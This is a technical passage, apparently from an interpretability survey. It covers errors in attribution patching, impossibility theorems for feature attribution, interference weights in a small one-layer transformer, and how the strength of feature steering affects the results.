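Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that estimating the effects of all components takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Measuring the effects exactly, by patching every neuron activation in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, would take 2.7 billion forward passes. They found two common reasons why the estimates missed components with large real effects.

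Gradient estimates can fail when attention is saturated. When only one position's score $s$ changes, its attention weight follows the curve $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is almost flat at both ends. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.0025. If the other prompt lowers the score to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the affected components takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

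The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through a later layer, as with the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found. Its real effect is 1, but if the gradient overstates the indirect part by 25%, the estimate is 5 − 5 = 0. To find such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. This average is good for finding candidates, but it doesn't estimate the net effect.

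They sort the components by estimated effect, then measure their actual effects by patching them in that order. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical bound on the effects they may have missed. A researcher could do the same for an SAE by ablating the top-ranked features and some random groups of the others. Without the random groups, the researcher would catch features that the estimate had ranked too high, but not those it had ranked too low.

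### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tried to calculate the error itself. For a change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ in a component's activation, they add a second-order term to the estimate:

$$\Delta L \approx \nabla L\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\mathbf{H}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{H}$, called the Hessian, contains the rates at which the slopes change. Take $F(x) = 3x - x^2/2$ at $x = 2$, where the output is 4 and the slope is 1. The gradient estimate is that removing the feature lowers the output by 2, but the actual drop is 4. The slope changes at a rate of −1, and the second-order term accounts for the missing 2. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the first estimate gives a reliability score. Here the score is 1, meaning the correction is as large as the estimate, so the estimate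 may be unreliable.

Most of the error in a gradient estimate arises in later layers, so a neuron's own activation function is a poor guide to it. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, with almost no correlation between the two. Their correction can fail where the function is locally flat. For $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$, the slope and its rate of change are both zero, so the correction adds nothing. Splitting the change into several steps, much as integrated gradients does, helps.

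They measured the error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. In GPT-2, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, one correction lowered the error from 18% to 12%, and a correction in five steps lowered it to 3%. In Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, but five steps lowered it to 18%. On factual prompts, the five-step error was still between 32% and 64% in all five models. They also tried integrated gradients on three of these models and got nearly the same errors. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the steps get finer, so their agreement on such large errors suggests that something besides curvature makes them differ from the reference measurements.

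By Zhang and Wang's count, the correction also takes more computation than exact patching, requiring two backward passes per component instead of one forward pass. There seems to be little reason to prefer the correction unless the calculations for many components can share a pass.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact patches to correct the estimates from attribution patching. Suppose that five sampled components have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90. The method adds the median error, 0.03, to the estimate for every unmeasured component. It uses the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when all the measurements were used on the components with the largest estimates.

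The gain was larger for effects averaged over many prompts, because a component's error tended to recur across prompts. On factual completion, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error of these averages by 75% to 79%. The method depends on errors having a consistent sign. The experiments covered neurons and attention heads, and the errors for SAE features may be less regular.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

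Even a perfectly calculated attribution may measure something other than what a researcher wants to know. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a strong version of this for attributions to a model's inputs, such as pixels or a loan applicant's credit score.

The theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, each input gets the same attribution as it would for its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both properties.

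With a single input, completeness alone causes a problem. If the input is 2 and the baseline is 0, the attribution must be $F(2)-F(0)$, regardless of how $F$ behaves between those points.

| Output | Attribution at $x=2$ | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(x,1)$ | 1 | No change |
| Rises from 0 to 3 at $x=1$, then falls in a straight line to 1 at $x=2$ and beyond | 1 | Output falls |

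An attribution of 1 is not enough to tell these functions apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any moderately rich class of models, including ordinary neural networks, no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing about the model's behaviour near the input. This result concerns the worst case, but they also found failures on average, in a theoretical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

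The same warning would apply if we treated a network's features as the inputs and its later layers as the model, because the mathematics does not depend on the inputs being pixels. An integrated-gradients score of 1 for the sadness feature would not show that slightly strengthening the feature makes the text gloomier.

Attribution can still be useful inside a network despite these theorems. In all three rows of the table, 1 is exactly the loss from setting the feature to zero, so the score is correct if that was the question. The theorems also do not cover activation times gradient, which is not complete. It has the opposite weakness, since the gradient is reliable for tiny changes but may fail for large ones. The theorems limit what someone can infer from the score alone, but interpretability researchers usually have the model and can test it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the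 question precisely and querying the model many times, which for an internal feature means ablating or steering it.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for attributions to groups. These results support testing related features together, as does the example of two redundant features.

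### Ranking features without gradients

Many researchers choose features by running the model on a set of prompts and using correlations, differences between averages or regressions to find features whose activations go up or down with some behaviour. Ma and colleagues picked their candidate reasoning features this way. This selection step uses neither gradients nor interventions. Researchers then ablate or steer the chosen features, hoping for a large effect.

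Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such scores cannot, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose, for example, that two prompts produce the activations (1, 0) and (2, 0) and the outputs 1 and 2. Both $F = x_1$ and $F = x_1 + 100x_2$ fit these data perfectly, because $x_2$ is zero on both prompts. Steering along $x_2$ has no effect under the first function but adds 100 to the output per unit under the second. Since both functions give identical data, they also give identical correlations, regressions and rankings.

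More generally, if an edit moves the activations partly in a direction in which the prompts never differ, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. In the researchers' experiments, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the compared prompts differed. This is partly because they compared prompts in groups of at most 11, while language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions per token. A larger set of prompts would cover more of these dimensions.

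The theorem also concerns what observational data can guarantee, so a ranking based on activations could still be accurate in practice, as Picozzi's was for KL divergence. Gradients avoid the ambiguity because they are computed from the model's function itself, including its slopes in directions that the prompts didn't cover.

### Three sources of disagreement

An association and an effect must be in the same units to be compared. Guo and colleagues fit a probe for each feature, here a linear regression of the output on how far the last token's activation extends along the feature's direction. They multiply the probe's slope by the size of an edit to predict the change in the output, then compare this prediction with the attribution for the same edit, averaged over prompts.

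A probe's slope can differ completely from the effect of an edit. Suppose that the activation has two coordinates that are always equal, $H = (X, X)$, and that the output is $F = x_2$. A probe on the first coordinate finds a slope of 1, because $x_1$ rises whenever $x_2$ does, so it predicts that raising $x_1$ by 1 will change the output by 1. But raising $x_1$ alone has no effect, because the output depends only on $x_2$.

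Guo and colleagues show that the gap between probe and attribution is always the sum of three terms and give a small example of each. The actual effects in the last column below follow from the same formulas.

| Source of the gap | Activation and output | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Actual average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | $H$ is −1 or 1; $F = x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
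| Omitted variable | $H = (X,X)$; $F = x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | $H$ is 0 or 2; $F = x^2/4$ | Set $H$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual comes from curvature. A straight line through the two points of $x^3$ has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. The omitted-variable term arises when the probe attributes to a feature the effect of something that merely varies with it, possibly at another token. The covariance term arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the output is more sensitive. In the last row, ablation removes nothing when $H$ is 0 and removes 2 when $H$ is 2, where the slope is 1. The estimated changes are therefore 0 and −2, which average −1, while the probe multiplies the average edit of −1 by its slope of 0.5 and gets −0.5. For steering, this term is zero because every prompt gets the same edit.

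The last row also shows that a gap between the two numbers can come from an error in the attribution. There, the probe happens to predict the actual effect, and the attribution is twice that effect. Determining which is more accurate in a real model requires intervening on that model.

### Results from four models

Guo and colleagues made this kind of comparison on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers, and the output was the log-probability of the right answer. They selected features on 7,063 prompts with FDFI, a statistical importance score that accounts for correlations between features, and tested those features on 1,755 other prompts.

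For the selected features, the median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's slope, depending on the model. Noise in the slopes could also produce a small ratio, so the researchers simulated slopes that differed from the attributions only by noise. The simulated median ratios were typically between 7% and 23%, and none of the 20,000 simulations for each model gave a ratio as low as the real one. The evidence is weaker for individual features, where a test of whether the gap between slope and attribution differed from zero was significant for 227 of 756 combinations of feature and task.

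Next, they steered 380 combinations chosen for their large probe slopes. The attribution was closer than the slope to the measured response in every case, and the slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. However, the median change in the answer's probability was less than 0.1%. A correctly calculated gradient has to be accurate for such a small change, so this test mostly confirms that the calculation works.

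The estimates remained useful for some larger edits but became less accurate as the edits grew. When the edit was as large as the feature's maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected combinations. At five times the maximum, this happened for 65% to 74% of them, and for 39% to 60% of those with large probe slopes. Researchers often steer at several times a feature's maximum, where the gradient may be of little use for predicting the result.

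Ablation is a more demanding test than tiny steering edits. Where removing a single feature had any effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing in large part because the researchers counted predictions of zero, which have no direction, as disagreements. The probe uses only the last token, so it has to predict zero whenever a feature is inactive there.

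Probes that average over all the prompt's tokens are a fairer comparison. They almost never had this problem, but they still predicted effects several times larger than the attributions, and in three of the four models they disagreed with the attributions on sign at least as often as the last-token probe did. This comparison used the attributions rather than measured ablations.

The sizes of the gradient estimates were less consistent than their signs. Their correlation with the measured effects, calculated within each task, averaged 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models.

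An example from Gemma-2-9B shows how much the rankings can differ. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that FDFI ranked first raised this to 0.353. Removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as long. The gradient-based estimates predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, and their selection rule accepted only tasks on which attribution had done better, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

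The same task also shows that adding up the estimates for individual features can mispredict the effect of removing them together. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the researchers removed the ten features that the attribution method had selected. The ten estimates added up to a rise of 0.32 in the standardised log-probability, but removing the features together lowered it by 0.07. The researchers also removed two of the features one at a time on that prompt, and the estimates for those two were close to the measured effects.

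### Choosing features for an intervention

The study also tested whether attribution leads to better choices of feature in the 28 combinations of model and task with at least two to choose between. With edits as large as the maximum activation, the feature with the highest attribution also had the largest steering response per unit in 16 of the 28. Choosing by FDFI score found that feature in 3 and choosing by the probe's slope found it in 1, while random choice would average 3.3. With edits of five times the maximum, choosing by attribution was right in only 5. The attributions and the steering responses came from the same prompts, which probably helped attribution.

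A test with held-out prompts avoids that problem. Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten features by several methods and ablated each set on prompts that had not been used to calculate the attributions. In all 28 qualifying combinations, the sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope. They also had larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23 combinations, but the uncertainty range for that difference included zero. The evidence that attribution outperforms simple correlations is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it outperforms FDFI. However, the attribution method chose its sets to maximise the estimated effect, which is close to what the test measured. A large effect on an answer's probability is also not always what a researcher wants from an intervention.

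*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GradSAE, a method for selecting features. GradSAE multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to that activation, averages the result over the input tokens, and ranks the features with positive scores. The researchers tested it on Gemma 2 9B Instruct, using questions about short passages that the model already answered correctly. For comparison, they also ranked features by average activation alone.

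| Features set to zero | Answers still correct, ranked by activation | Answers still correct, ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |

Removing the lowest-ranked features left at least 98% of the answers correct under either ranking. The gap at ten features shows that using the gradient greatly improves the choice of what to remove. The researchers removed the features in groups, so the result does not show that the individual scores are accurate.

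The results were much weaker when Shu and colleagues tried to produce a particular answer. They replaced the top features for one question with the top features from another question about the same passage, to make the model answer the other question. With ten features, it gave exactly the other answer 8.0% of the time, compared with 4.6% for features chosen by activation. A feature can therefore be necessary for one answer without being enough to produce another. With 30 features, the rates fell to 3.6% and 1.0%, which the researchers attribute to less coherent output.

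## Telling large weights from useful ones

Every ranking so far depends on the prompts that produced it. A model's weights don't change between prompts, so reading them directly would give a description of the model that applies to every prompt. But starting with the largest weights can mislead. In a small language model where researchers checked this thoroughly, some of the largest weights connected tokens that never occur together in the training text.

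### Connections between features

Two features in different layers interact because the earlier one adds its decoder direction to the residual stream and the later one reads the stream with its encoder vector. The direct connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ therefore has a fixed strength, called a virtual weight:

$$V_{st} = \mathbf{d}_s\cdot\mathbf{e}_t$$

Replacing $\mathbf{e}_t$ with the vector that the model uses to compute an output token's logit gives the virtual weight from the feature to that token. If the virtual weight is 2 and the feature's raw activation is 1.5, the feature directly adds 3 to the logit.

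Virtual weights have the same scaling ambiguity as raw activations. Lengthening a feature's encoder vector and shortening its decoder direction makes its incoming weights larger and its outgoing weights smaller. This rescaling doesn't affect a ranking of one feature's weights to the output tokens, but it can change a ranking that mixes weights from different features.

### Why some weights serve no purpose

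In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study the connections, rather than the directions, of the toy network that stores features in superposition. The network has to copy its input features to its output. With five features, each input would ideally have a weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to the other four. When the features are arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, the weights are instead the cosines of the angles between the features' directions, which gives 1 to a feature's own output, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two.

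Of the 25 virtual weights, 20 serve no purpose. The network cannot set them to zero while keeping the five useful ones, because all 25 come from the same ten numbers, two per feature. Researchers call the 20 useless ones interference weights.

An interference weight with a larger magnitude can do less harm than one with a smaller magnitude. Suppose only one feature is ever active and the outputs have no bias. The weight of −0.81 gives a wrong output a negative input, which ReLU turns into zero, so deleting the weight changes nothing. The weight of 0.31 makes a wrong output positive, so deleting it would improve the result.

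In the pentagon, a researcher could still find the wanted weights by keeping only the largest. Olah and colleagues therefore trained a harder example, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and wanted connections of many different strengths. Wanted and interference weights then overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. (They ask readers to treat all of these results as preliminary.)

They also offer two definitions of interference. One compares each weight with the value it would have in an ideal network that did not have to compress its features. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The second is easier to apply to a real language model because nobody knows the ideal weights.

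### Unused connections in larger models

In *Circuit Tracing*, published in the Anthropic interpretability team's Transformer Circuits Thread, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found signs of interference in an 18-layer language model. Many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear connection to games. For 1,000 features, they then checked about 150 million tokens to see which connected pairs were ever active together. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. They regard this as only suggestive, since those pairs might be active together on text outside the sample.

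Studying a narrow task can reduce interference. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on two-digit addition problems, most of the connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connected to features for sums ending in 5.

Another is to weight each connection by how the two features behave on real text. For a source with activation $a_i$ and a target with activation $a_j$, their target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is

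$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted toward tokens where the target is strongly active. A virtual weight of 5 between features that are never active together scores 0. A weight of 0.5 scores 2 if the source's weighted average is 4.

TWERA made the game feature's connections easier to interpret, but it handles inhibition badly. If a strong negative weight always keeps its target inactive, the two features are never active together and the weight scores 0, even though the model may rely on that inhibition. Many extremely small virtual weights also get high scores, so TWERA does more than filter out interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA's dependence on a dataset limits its reliability as a fully weight-based method. The objection is fair, but any measure of whether a model uses a connection has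 to depend on some set of inputs.

### Expanding a one-layer model

None of this showed that a particular large weight in a trained language model was interference. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a transformer small enough to check for this. It has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its multi-layer perceptron with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus an error term for whatever the transcoder missed.

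They then wrote out every virtual weight between input tokens, positions, features and output tokens. The weights form six families. Three lead to the output tokens: directly from the input, from the input through attention, and from the features. Two lead from the input to the features, either directly or through attention, and the sixth determines where attention goes. Together the families contain about 331 million weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

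The original model tightly constrains these weights. For example, there are 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, direct connections from input tokens to output tokens, but the model has only 256 numbers for each token as an input and another 256 for it as an output, about 2.1 million in total. So training cannot adjust one connection without affecting many others.

For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a continuation that never occurs after "IN" in the training set. Whenever that weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" because other paths outweigh this weight's contribution to "utions".

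### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output distribution, averaged over text. They calculate it with the Fisher estimate of KL divergence, which Picozzi used for features. For a weight $w$ leading to an output token, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p$ is the probability that the model gives the output token. If the token is implausible whenever the source is active, $p$ is close to zero and even a large weight has little effect.

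A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove that weight. A positive value means the weight improves predictions, and a negative value means it harms them. An ineffective weight cannot be very helpful or very harmful, but an effective one can be either.

The made-up weights below show how the measures can differ. The scores are averages over the times when the source is active, with $s = 1$.

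| Weight | Size | Probability the model gives the token | How often the token comes next | Effectiveness (nats) | Helpfulness (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.01% | Never | 0.00045 | −0.0001 |
| B | 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| C | 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.08 | −0.035 |

Weight A, like the one from "IN" to "utions", is the largest but has almost no effect. B and C have the same size and effectiveness. Removing either one increases the loss by 0.865 nats when its token comes next and decreases it by 0.135 nats when it doesn't, so B is helpful and C is harmful only because B's token comes next more often.

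The claims that a weight is large, that it is influential and that it is useful are separate. Its size can be checked from the weights alone. Checking its influence also requires running the model on text, and checking its usefulness requires knowing the correct next tokens as well.

### Where size works and where it fails

For the token "IN", sorting by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list than sorting by size. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also upper-case continuations. "utions" has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the top tokens. The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the highest.

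Size is a good guide to usefulness in other cases. Turner and colleagues describe a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are quite helpful. The feature's strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European", which also makes sense, and sorting by effectiveness instead changes little. So a large weight can be useful, but its size alone doesn't show whether it is.

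The measurements also showed that a feature active on newlines in code depends less on token position than its largest weights suggest. Its largest positive input weights come from token positions, but a second set of position inputs, arriving through attention, almost cancels them out. The direct weight from the newline token is small, and those from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. Attention signals that the text contains code, and the negative weights keep the feature from activating on the wrong kind of whitespace. The newline and whitespace weights ranked high by effectiveness, which revealed inhibition that a list of the largest positive weights would have omitted.

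Sorting by effectiveness does not filter out all the harmful weights, though. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting moves the Arabic-script weights down the list, but the feature's most harmful weights are still mixed with helpful ones among its most effective connections.

To see how common this is, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, sampling more heavily at the extremes of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle, and only helpful ones were at the very top. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. These results are compatible with the French example,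 since a weight can rank highly for one feature and still fall in the middle range for its family. Size separated helpful from harmful weights much less consistently, and both kinds appeared across the whole range of sizes.

### Removing the least effective weights

Turner and colleagues next deleted weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. Removing 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. For comparison, the full model's loss is 3.38. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the loss much more at every level of pruning.

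Pruning researchers, who delete weights to reduce the computation a network needs, have reached similar conclusions. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) describes Wanda, a method that multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input. Wanda recovers much of the performance of methods that require far more computation. The comparison with pruning is imperfect because a virtual weight is a product of the model's own weight matrices, so deleting one from the expanded model does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters.

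The 70% figure still leaves about 99 million weights to interpret. When the researchers cut the expanded model to about the size of the original, it performed much worse. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and tens of percent had a statistically clear benefit. Better scoring would therefore not reduce the model to a few connections, at least if the aim is to keep every helpful one.

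A less strict aim would require fewer weights. The sample suggests that about 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, while preserving 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates sum the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could have a different effect. Even 2.4% of the 331 million weights is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

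Averages can also hide rare uses. A weight that changes the output by 0.1 nats on one token in 200 million has an effectiveness of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which falls below the cut-off for removing 85% of the weights. Someone studying how a model handles an unusual request would need to measure effectiveness on that kind of text.

Interference weights may matter on unusual inputs too. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. So a weight that is useless on the training data may not be safe to ignore.

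### Models trained with fewer weights

Researchers can also force most of a model's weights to zero during training. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), this produced circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. However, sparser weights generally make a model less capable. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication by Drori, which found that the small circuits can misrepresent how the model computes its answers.

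Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights in two weight-sparse transformers and two ordinary ones. These weights were the models' own parameters, not virtual weights. They removed a weight, found the text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing that text. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that covered everything would recover the full effect without explaining anything.

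On new text, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in the two sparse models reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the two ordinary ones. In Pythia-70m, the model with the 0.4% rate, 12% of the weights had passed on the text used to write the rules. Without new text, the researchers would have greatly overestimated how many weights they could explain. Weights with large effects on the loss were the most likely to be interpretable, and roughly a quarter of them passed in the sparse models.

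### Applying this to large models

Larger models probably have interference weights too, since they also represent many features in fewer dimensions. The "utions" example is strong evidence because it involves only input and output tokens, so a badly trained transcoder cannot have caused it. The percentages are much less likely to be the same in larger models.

In the one-layer model, a researcher can list every path to the output. In a deeper model, a feature can also act through attention heads and other features in later layers, so a connection with a small direct weight may have a large total effect. The one-layer model also has no normalisation, which in most language models makes the effect of a virtual weight vary with the length of the residual stream vector at each token.

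The estimate that tens of percent of the weights are helpful also depends on the choice of features. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that several of their transcoder's features are polysemantic, and they suspect that the attention heads are too. Describing the same model with different units, such as parts of speech instead of individual tokens, might require far fewer connections.

Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation. A weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and the researchers used a billion tokens to estimate the average for each weight in their random samples. A formula makes the calculation fast for weights leading directly to output tokens, but the other families require separate ablations. A dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion possible pairs, so nobody could test them all this way.

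Researchers working on large models therefore still use proxies such as TWERA. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic researchers compared two features that both activated on the word "green" and promoted similar tokens. The first had strong TWERA connections to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and the second to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". Asked the colour of grass, the model changed its answer from "Green" to "Red" only when the researchers inhibited the second feature.

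They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5. When Claude was given only the text that activated each feature most strongly, the average was 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the TWERA connections improved it to 0.381, and also adding the tokens that each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample. Even with all this information, the ranking was often wrong, so the researchers would still have had to steer the features to find the right one.

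## Steering at several strengths and in different contexts

Inhibiting the right "green" feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but only on one prompt. When researchers steer a feature at several strengths and in other sentences, the results are often less orderly than the first success suggests.

### Choosing the strengths

In a dose-response test, a researcher steers one feature at a range of strengths and plots the output against strength. Papers use different units for strength. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a feature's direction by a scale such as the feature's maximum activation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses the activation of whichever feature is most active on the prompt, and *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the average length of the activation vectors. If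 those three values were 12, 20 and 48, "a factor of 1" would mean adding 12, 20 or 48, depending on the paper.

For a claim about what a feature does in ordinary text, the most useful way to measure steering strength is relative to the feature's own range of activations, because this shows whether the model ever reaches the strengths tested. A high percentile of those activations, such as the 99th, is a more stable reference than the maximum, which tends to rise as one samples more text. A researcher might test a quarter, half and all of the percentile value, then 2, 5 and 10 times that value to see where the behaviour breaks down, and report results for the lower and higher strengths separately.

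The test also needs a run at strength zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses this run to check that the researchers' copy of the model behaves like the system that produced the original responses. The model always outputs its most likely token, so random sampling cannot cause differences between strengths.

Steering with negative strengths shows whether the effect reverses, but the results are hard to interpret for SAE features because SAE encoders never output negative values. In one of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, so pushing one below zero would have activated the other. If a strongly negative sadness feature makes a model write about food, the result may only reflect what lies in the opposite direction. Setting the feature to zero is the better test of what its absence does.

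Every run should get one score for the intended change and another for damage to the rest of the output. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures how far the activations move towards the target, the total size of the change, the cross-entropy of the output (its average negative log-probability per token) and the length of the response. When the researchers steered towards compassion, one method lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at coefficients of 4 or more, while two others did not lengthen them. A judge looking only for compassion could have missed this increase, and a longer response also gives a concept more chances to appear.

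If the researcher then picks the best strength, the reported score should come from other prompts, so that the choice does not inflate it.

### The Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum

In the best-known steering result, Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its maximum activation. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

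This is good evidence for the label, because it shows that later layers can turn this direction into text about that particular bridge. It is much weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths. Some passage in the data must have activated the feature at its maximum, and models do not normally claim to be a bridge after reading about one. Either the behaviour is different in kind at 10 times the maximum, or it comes from clamping the feature at every token instead of the few where it would normally be active. Clamping it at every token at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the maximum would help to separate these explanations. A gradient cannot replace these tests, because its linear estimate often fails for edits this large.

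Because of normalisation, strong steering also weakens everything else that later layers read from the residual stream. Suppose the stream has length 48 and no component along the feature's direction, and the feature's maximum activation is 12. Clamping the feature at 12 raises the length to about 49.5, so after normalisation the rest of the stream keeps 97% of its usual size. Clamping it at 120 raises the length to about 129, and the rest keeps only 37%. Part of the effect of strong steering may therefore come from the model losing information about the prompt.

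*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that if someone adds a direction at every token of a transformer and keeps increasing the strength, the logits approach values that depend only on the direction and not on the prompt. Claude was still answering questions at 10 times the maximum, so it was evidently some way from this limit. But the theorem means that similar behaviour across prompts at very high strengths is weak evidence of a consistent feature, because any direction would eventually produce it.

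### Why the response curve bends

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyse moderate strengths. Their steering vectors are differences of means: the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. Their model is deliberately simple. It assigns each context a vector, converts that vector directly into logits, and has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. In such a model, steering at strength $\alpha$ changes a token's probability from $p(z)$ to

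$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

where $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. The rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \overline{M}_\alpha$$

where $\overline{M}_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above average. But steering keeps shifting probability towards tokens with high $M$, so the average rises and eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest value.

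In a made-up vocabulary of three words, "fine" has a probability of 79% and $M = 0$, "sad" has 20% and $M = 1$, and "despair" has 1% and $M = 2$.

| Strength | "fine" | "sad" | "despair" | "sad" and "despair" together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0.02% | 3.3% |
| 0 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| 2 | 28.1% | 52.5% | 19.4% | 71.9% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 26.3% | 71.8% | 98.1% |
| 8 | <0.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% | >99.9% |

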